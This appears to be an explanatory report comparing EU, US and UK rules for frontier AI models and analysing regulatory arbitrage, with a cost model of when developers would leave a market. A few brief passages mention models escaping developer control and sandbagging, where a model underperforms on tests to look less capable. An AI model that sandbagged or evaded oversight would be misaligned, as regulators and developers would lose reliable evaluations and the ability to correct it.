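# Regulatory arbitrage in AI safety rules across the EU, the US and the UK, and whether common abort thresholds could prevent it

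## Rules for the most powerful AI models in the EU, the US and the UK

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models in different ways. A handful of companies build these models, and a single model can reach users in all three places on the day it comes out. The legal duties nevertheless differ from place to place: in who has to comply, in what a developer must do before release, and in what non-compliance costs. A developer may therefore gain by building, releasing or running a model where the rules are weakest, which lawyers and economists call regulatory arbitrage. One conceivable answer is for governments to adopt common abort thresholds, meaning criteria fixed in advance at which the training, release or operation of a model must stop. ("Abort threshold" is a working term. It has no settled meaning in law.)

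As of 4 December 2026, the EU has a binding regulation covering the most powerful AI models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August. The US has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. California has a law on frontier models in force, New York and Illinois have laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the President has ordered a voluntary federal scheme. The UK has no general law on such models and tests them by agreement with the companies.

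### What the rules regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and translating contracts. Developers train these models by using computers to adjust billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a very large body of data.

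Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

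Laws use compute as a scope threshold, a figure that decides whether the law applies. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules tied to the characteristics of models, including compute, may quickly go out of date, and that giving a regulator the power to update them may not be an easy fix. It proposed regulating the large companies that build the models, as US law already does in finance and insurance. The US state laws combine the two approaches, with a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the company.

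An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers may give it hacking exercises, ask it questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon, or watch whether it tries to get round its operators' controls. A dangerous result is fairly strong evidence, but a harmless one is weaker because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on such results. It lists the risks the company tests for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or make a decision. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but much of the new law makes them compulsory.

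Public release means that outsiders can use the model. Internal deployment means that the company uses it itself, for instance to write code or run experiments, before release or without ever releasing it. Some of the gravest risks can arise without a release, because a thief can steal an unreleased model's weights and the model can escape its developer's controls. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale does not cover those risks.

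Rules can also differ in what makes them apply to a model. A place-based rule applies because the developer is based in the territory or does its work there, while a market-based rule applies because the model is offered or used there, wherever the developer built it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, mainly regulates access to the EU market. It binds any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on that market, even one with no establishment in the EU. Providers based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. A company that moves its laboratory to another continent is therefore still bound by the Act if it continues to offer its models in the EU.

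Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model counts as having such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

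This is a presumption that the provider can rebut. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. With the notification, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. It may amend the threshold as the technology changes.

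For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department in charge;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

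The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail on these duties. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

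The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign, as at least one large developer has chosen, must show compliance by some other adequate means and may face more questions from the AI Office. It also has more room to argue about what the Act requires.

Developers can avoid the Act's rules mainly through its exclusions. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also does not cover models built solely for scientific research, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same military model to civilian customers still has duties for those sales.

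The Act is least clear about models used only inside the company that developed them. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and a company that keeps its model to itself may never do either. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. However, the notification duty can arise during training, and the risk assessment must cover risks from development. But both duties apply only to providers, and a company with no plan to sell its model can argue that it is not one. The natural reading is that European law governs a model's development and internal use if the model is on the market or headed there, but does little to regulate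 a model that never leaves the company.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

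The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and they ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These amendments concern particular uses of AI and do not change the 10^25 threshold or postpone the duties for models with systemic risk.

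### The United States: federal policy

The US has no single federal law governing the development or use of AI, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (October 2026), Slaughter and May's interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs government agencies and does not by itself create duties for private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and most of its provisions are about defending government networks.

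Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which covers frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmarking process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask for that determination, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners will get early access.

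The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the general public. Commentators tend to describe this loosely as a 30-day window before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but the administration cut it to meet objections from industry, according to Slaughter and May. Under the order, the section also cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

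Measured capability is in principle a better criterion than compute, because it is closer to the risks that worry people. But this benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help to make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. And because the process is classified, developers may have only a limited idea of where the threshold lies, a concern the Cravath lawyers also raise. That may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a classified process would be an awkward basis for a binding rule, or for one that foreign governments were supposed to share.

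Although the US approach is voluntary, the federal government used an export-control directive in June to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Its general policy is still to rely on industry-led safeguards, among which Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam also notes that several bipartisan bills would make audits, incident reports and pre-deployment evaluations compulsory. None has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), it would write the states' approach to frontier models into federal law while overriding certain state laws for three years.

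### The United States: state laws

For now, binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among them on a central duty to publish and implement a safety framework. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute, so the status can apply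 from the start of training. A *large* frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Large developers have most of the duties. They must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,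 or evades the control of its developer or user. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and restrictions.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's law requires disclosure to the public, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators. The exception in California is for internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

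Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If it caused $10 million in damage but injured no one, it would apparently not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

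The statute does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Each company defines its own thresholds and must by law follow them. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A cautious company therefore has stricter legal duties than a careless one, which is an odd incentive. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a fair defence of a first law, though it means leaving the substance of safety to the developer for now.

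The penalties are light by European standards. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaches its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, and the fine is negligible for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. Any deterrent would have to come from publicity, lawsuits or the statute's whistleblower protections.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but is now close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) replaces the original text with one that uses California's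 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its framework. The codified version gives an effective date of 1 January 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

New York's law differs from California's mostly in supervision. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules, so the duties may grow without a new statute. A large developer that wants to report on internal use less often than quarterly needs the office's agreement, while in California it need only give notice. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current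 disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence.

Illinois went furthest with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the familiar duties: a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and periodic summaries on internal use. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

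The new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster calls these safety audits of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits. The second description fits better because the law is built on the developer's own framework. A compliance audit can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it doesn't establish whether the promised tests were good enough.

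A developer also cannot avoid these laws by settling outside the three states. The New York act applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a model can be covered because of where it is built or where it is used. California's statute has no clause on territory. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. This is one law firm's reading, and a foreign developer might still contest whether a state can demand reports on a model that the developer uses only in its own country.

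California and New York have an exemption for federal work comparable to the EU's military exclusion. Neither state's law counts lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Both states also let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than their own, including one adopted later. A developer that complies with the designated rule then satisfies the state's reporting rule too.

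### The United Kingdom

The UK has neither a compute threshold nor a duty to publish a safety framework. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards, in some cases before release. Developers give AISI access by agreement. AISI can share its findings with a developer, but no statute requires the developer to submit a model or act on the findings.

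Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Ministers never put a bill before Parliament, and the plan lapsed. When pressure for a law returned in the autumn of 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, resisted it. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has said that he will use the UK's G20 presidency next year to make AI a central issue, and that a new global code will follow.

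Narayan argued that the UK has in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese cites lawyers who were not persuaded. John Buyers of the firm CMS called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. UK copyright law also covers training only when it takes place in the UK. Getty Images, which sued the developer Stability AI in the English courts over the use of its photographs, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened there. Even if Narayan were right about British laboratories, his argument would not apply to models that companies train in America and sell in London.

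Existing UK regulators oversee some uses of these models. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and insurers, Ofcom regulates online safety, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, approves medical devices that contain AI. A 2023 government white paper gave such regulators five principles to apply within their own fields, including safety and transparency, but did not put the principles into law. The regulators' powers cover activities such as processing personal data or selling a medical device, rather than the general capability of the underlying model. Apart from a new clause on stopping a model, the British state depends on the companies' cooperation to oversee that capability.

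### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What attaches the rule | Main duties | Reach over internal models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable) | Placing a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Little, if the model never goes to market and the use is purely internal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
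| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | No territorial clause; lawyers read it as access by users in the state | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Yes: framework, and summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same lines as California | Development, deployment or operation in the state, even in part | As California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement | Yes: framework, and summaries every three months | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers) |
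| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for large ones | Lawyers read it as access by users in the state | As New York, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes: framework, and periodic summaries | Civil penalties |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced cyber capabilities, by a classified benchmark | The developer's choice to take part | None; optional government access for up to 30 days | Possible before release, by agreement | None |
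| UK | No frontier category | AISI: agreement with the developer. Regulators: the activity in question | None specific to frontier models | Only by agreement | None specific to frontier models |

For example, an American company with $2 billion in revenue might train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, such as the 400-billion-parameter model above, and want to sell access to it everywhere.

In the EU, the model's training compute is five times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission. Unless it can show that the model is an exception, it must also evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights, or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. In California, the same model is at half the threshold. If the company has no bigger model, it is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and does not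 have to produce a framework or a transparency report. The same will be true in New York and Illinois from January. Executive Order 14409 might cover the model, since the order's benchmark does not depend on compute, but the company may decline to take part. In the UK, AISI may ask to test the model.

If the company puts another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the Californian duties begin. More models across the industry will cross the threshold as training compute grows. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP today and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

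In some cases, California's rules are stricter than the EU's. Suppose the company trains a second model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it in-house to speed up its own research. The model is well above both compute thresholds. In California, the company is now a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework that deals with the risks of internal use and, every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. Under the AI Act, the company probably has no duties for this model as long as its use is purely internal and no product depends on it.

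## What regulatory arbitrage is and when it pays

Regulatory arbitrage means changing where or how a company does something so that a weaker rule applies, without substantially changing the activity itself. The term comes from finance, where an arbitrageur buys a thing in one market and sells it for more in another. In regulatory arbitrage, the law creates the difference in price. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment.

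Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes jurisdictional from categorical arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences in law between places. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users under less strict privacy law. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences in the rules for different legal categories, often within one place. Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, which let it avoid the costs of being an employer while getting much the same work from them.

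Arbitrage differs from law-breaking because the company obeys the rules that apply to it, or at least has a reasonable argument that it does. Uber had such an argument for how it classified its drivers. Its Greyball software, which showed suspected inspectors a fake version of the app and blocked them from booking rides, was harder to defend. London's transport authority cited Greyball when it refused Uber a new licence in 2017. The legal scholar Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion.

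Arbitrage differs from lobbying in that the company accepts the rules as they are instead of trying to change them. Uber did both. Taxi laws obstructed its business in most of the world, so it could not build a global company just by picking lenient cities, and it campaigned to change the laws. In practice the two support each other, because a company that can credibly threaten to leave has more influence when it lobbies.

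Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract companies. When Google offered to build a few experimental fibre networks in American cities, it expected 10 to 50 proposals and received 1,100. According to Pollman, the most attractive cities were those that promised to cut administrative costs and delays. Regulatory competition can occur even under a single law. The EU AI Act provides for national "sandboxes", supervised schemes for testing AI systems, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that providers will choose between them according to how strict they appear.

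### Forms of arbitrage in AI

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of avoision under the AI Act, meaning conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. The taxonomy sorts this conduct by how much of the Act still applies afterwards. A company may put itself outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties.

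Moving the company is the most obvious way to escape a law, but it works only against place-based rules, so it does not work against the AI Act. A developer can also stay where it is and train its models elsewhere. Yew and colleagues suggest this could help even under the AI Act, because the Act's copyright duty refers to EU law, and it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. However, courts may not treat a server's location as decisive. Google once argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

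The surest way for a company to escape a market-based rule is to withhold its product from that market. This is a borderline case of arbitrage because the company also gives up the sales. Yew and colleagues suggest ways a company might try to avoid the duties and keep the sales. For instance, it could run a model abroad and have a person there use the output to make decisions about Europeans, then argue that nobody used the model's output in the EU. The Act's drafters foresaw something like this, and Recital 22 extends the Act to providers abroad whose output is intended for use in the EU. A company could still argue that the only output used there was the person's decision.

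A developer can keep a model outside the AI Act, though not outside California's law, by using it only in-house to write code or run experiments and selling only the results. It might also invoke the Act's exemption for models built solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They compare relying on it to Japan's use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. They also worry that models and data from exempt research would "leak" into commercial products.

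A model that stays just under a scope threshold falls into a category with lighter rules. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. It could also spread training over many scattered devices, which makes the total compute hard to measure. Staying under the threshold is probably more useful to companies behind the frontier than to those at it. Yew and colleagues cite small models that nearly match larger ones on some benchmarks, but a leading developer sells the best performance it can get, and using less compute usually lowers performance. The Commission can also designate smaller models for the stricter category, which limits the gain.

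Finally, a company can split a system between legal entities so that the one with the heavier duties does less, or has less to lose. For example, one firm might train a model and another sell it under its own name. Under the AI Act, the heaviest duties generally fall on the provider, and a customer that changes an AI system's intended purpose can become the provider in the supplier's place. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe the intended purpose narrowly. Similar disputes arose under the GDPR, where Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, were responsible for telling students how their data was used. But California counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large developer gains nothing there by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

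Most of this taxonomy is conjecture. The Act was new when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they acknowledge that little documentation existed of companies avoiding it, so they argued largely from precedents in other industries. At least one of their examples, sandbagging, also fits their definition poorly. A developer that sandbags makes a model underperform on tests so that it looks less capable than it is. Yew and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which lowered a car's emissions during testing. But those devices were illegal, and a developer that deceived the Commission this way would probably be breaking the law too.

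### How governments and companies respond to each other

A government can change its rules when companies avoid them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade, which here seems to include lawful avoidance. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then withdraw from the market, as Google did in China rather than comply with censorship.

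The game has four possible outcomes in a single country: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal. Partial evasion is likely when a government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes. It distorts competition because companies that comply bear costs that their rivals avoid.

In these terms, the EU made its enforcement move in advance by writing a rule that applies to developers who serve its market. A developer can comply, look for an exclusion or give up European customers.

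Between countries, the model again has four outcomes. Each country may keep its own rules and accept some arbitrage. Countries may harmonise their rules or recognise each other's. One large jurisdiction may set the standard for everyone, or rules may diverge so far that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, presents this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit the gaps a government leaves, but if every government closes its gaps in its own way, serving all their markets becomes expensive.

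Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules for things like computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where doing so clearly benefits them. After they wrote, California, New York and Illinois passed closely similar laws on frontier models, which is some evidence that governments will copy one another when copying is easy. It is weaker evidence about the EU and the US, whose governments disagree about whether there should be binding rules at all.

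### Races to the bottom and to the top

Arbitrage by companies and competition between governments can combine into a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules because it fears losing companies to the others. This can happen only if companies can escape a rule by moving, moving is fairly cheap, and governments value the investment more than the protection they give up. Frontier AI makes the last condition easier to meet, because the host country gets the jobs and tax revenue while a serious accident could harm people anywhere. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an opinion piece published by United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala warns of such a race and argues that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive edge. He does not name a developer that has moved.

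The Delaware effect is the classic example. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as the duties of its directors, wherever it does business. A company with factories in Ohio and customers in Texas can therefore choose Delaware's corporate law by filing papers and paying a fee. This works only if the choice is cheap, courts elsewhere respect it, and the chosen state earns enough from fees and taxes to make attracting companies worthwhile.

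Critics have argued since the 1970s that Delaware is an example of a race to the bottom, in which the state attracts managers by weakening shareholder protection. Defenders reply that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives managers a reason to choose good law. That defence would work less well for AI safety, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm do not buy or sell the developer's shares. But the frontier AI laws of the EU and the American states do not let a developer choose its rules by incorporating elsewhere, so a pure Delaware effect is unlikely.

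The California effect works in the opposite direction. California adopted stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the US, manufacturers built cars to meet them, and other states later adopted the same limits. In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel named the effect after this case. The effect requires a market too large for companies to give up, a rule that applies to whatever is sold there, and economies of scale that make separate versions expensive. Companies that already meet the strict standard may then support it elsewhere, because it raises their rivals' costs.

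Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made a similar argument about the EU's influence on global markets. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide of their own accord, and de jure when foreign governments adopt similar laws. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate is a de facto case. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions:

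- a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to lose;
- the capacity to write and enforce rules;
- the political will to make them strict;
- an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot move away, such as consumers as opposed to capital;
- non-divisibility, meaning that a company finds it better to follow one standard everywhere than to have a different version for each market.

Bradford argues that non-divisibility explains more of the Brussels effect than any other factor, but it applies to only some of what frontier developers do. A developer usually trains one main model for all its customers. It cannot secure the weights against theft for Europeans alone, and a test of whether the model can help to build a weapon has the same result in every country, so complying with the EU's rules on security and testing benefits people elsewhere too. But a developer can easily vary access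 by market, by blocking users, switching off a feature or releasing the model six months later. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about how companies build and test models than for rules about how they offer them.

Forecasts for the AI Act differ. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect were likely for parts of the proposed Act, especially among large American companies with "high-risk" systems. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, is more doubtful. He argues that the risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies, that the market may be less concentrated, and that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to serve as a global standard. He expects regulators to learn from one another and copy selectively.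 His argument about concentration is weaker for frontier models, which only a few companies build, but the one about open-endedness seems stronger, because a developer can't adopt a standard worldwide until it knows what the standard requires.

### When leaving pays

The Brussels effect works only if the company would rather comply than leave. Pollman quotes the tax scholar Victor Fleischer's condition for rational arbitrage, which is that the regulatory savings must exceed the added transaction costs. For an AI developer, it can be written out as follows. The developer avoids a jurisdiction when

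compliance cost saved + delay avoided > moving cost + sales lost there.

Each term is an amount of money over the commercial life of one model, and "sales" means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. The compliance cost saved is the cost of complying with the rules the company escapes, minus the cost of complying with those it would face instead. If the alternative jurisdiction has much the same rules, the saving is close to zero, however expensive the rules are.

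The following figures are invented. Suppose a developer earns €48 billion worldwide from a model, €10 billion of it from one jurisdiction. Complying with that jurisdiction's rules costs €1 billion, and moving the company's operations out would cost €0.3 billion. The rules cause no delay, and other countries have no comparable rules.

Under a place-based rule, the company can move its laboratory abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Moving costs €0.3 billion and saves €1 billion, so the company moves and is €0.7 billion better off.

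Under a market-based rule, the company gains nothing by moving its laboratory, because it would pay €0.3 billion to move and still owe the €1 billion. To avoid the €1 billion, it would also have to give up the market, which would bring the cost of leaving to €10.3 billion, so it stays.

Now suppose that the authority can also order the company to halt the model worldwide, and that the halt would last for a quarter of the model's commercial life. The company would lose a quarter of €48 billion, or €12 billion. If it is certain the order will come, staying costs €13 billion and leaving costs €10.3 billion, so leaving pays, assuming that it puts the company beyond the authority's reach.

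If the halt applied only within the jurisdiction, it would cost a quarter of €10 billion, or €2.5 billion. Staying would then cost €3.5 billion in total, far less than leaving.

| Design of the rule | Cost avoided by escaping (€ billion) | Cost of escaping (€ billion) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-based, no stop | 1 | 0.3 | Company moves and still sells there |
| Market-based, no stop | 1 | 10.3 | Company stays |
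| Market-based, certain worldwide stop | 1 + 12 = 13 | 10.3 | Company leaves |
| Market-based, certain local stop | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 10.3 | Company stays |

A local stop does not drive companies out because it cannot cost them more than their local sales, which they would also lose by leaving. A permanent local ban would cost €10 billion. A company certain of such a ban would save €0.7 billion by leaving early, but the regulator would get the same result, because the model would be off sale either way.

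In practice, a stop is uncertain. If the probability of the worldwide stop is p, leaving pays when 1 + 12p > 10.3, which means when p is above about 78%. A company that put the chance at 50% would stay. If the worldwide stop were permanent and cost the full €48 billion, the break-even probability would fall to about 19%. It also depends on the size of the market. If the jurisdiction accounted for only €1 billion of sales, leaving would cost €1.3 billion, and the break-even probability for the €12 billion stop would be 2.5%.

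Delay further increases the incentive to escape place-based rules. Suppose approval takes a tenth of a model's commercial life. If the rule binds everything the developer does from a territory, the wait holds up sales worldwide and costs €4.8 billion. If the rule covers only sales in the territory, the developer can launch elsewhere in the meantime, and the wait costs €1 billion.

Delays and stops probably matter more to frontier developers than the direct costs of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. These estimates do not seem to be meant for frontier models, and they differ greatly when applied to one, since 17% of a €1 billion development budget is €170 million. But even €170 million is small next to the losses from a halt in worldwide sales.

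The invented moving cost, however, may be too low. Pollman argues that companies don't exploit differences between laws more often partly because laws come bundled with other things a company needs. Technology companies have stayed in California despite high taxes and costs because skilled workers and investors are there, and because the state's labour law makes it easy to hire people from competitors. If moving cost €3 billion instead of €0.3 billion, the company in the example would stay even under the place-based rule.

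But a company may not have to move everything. When American rules made it hard to test drones, Amazon shifted its drone research to the UK and a site in Canada but kept its headquarters in Seattle. An AI developer might likewise move its training runs or a legal entity and leave its researchers where they are. Pollman also notes that a company can lose its "social license", or public acceptance, through aggressive arbitrage, as Uber found in London. But that depends on the public noticing, and a change in where a company trains its models is much less visible than an unlicensed taxi.

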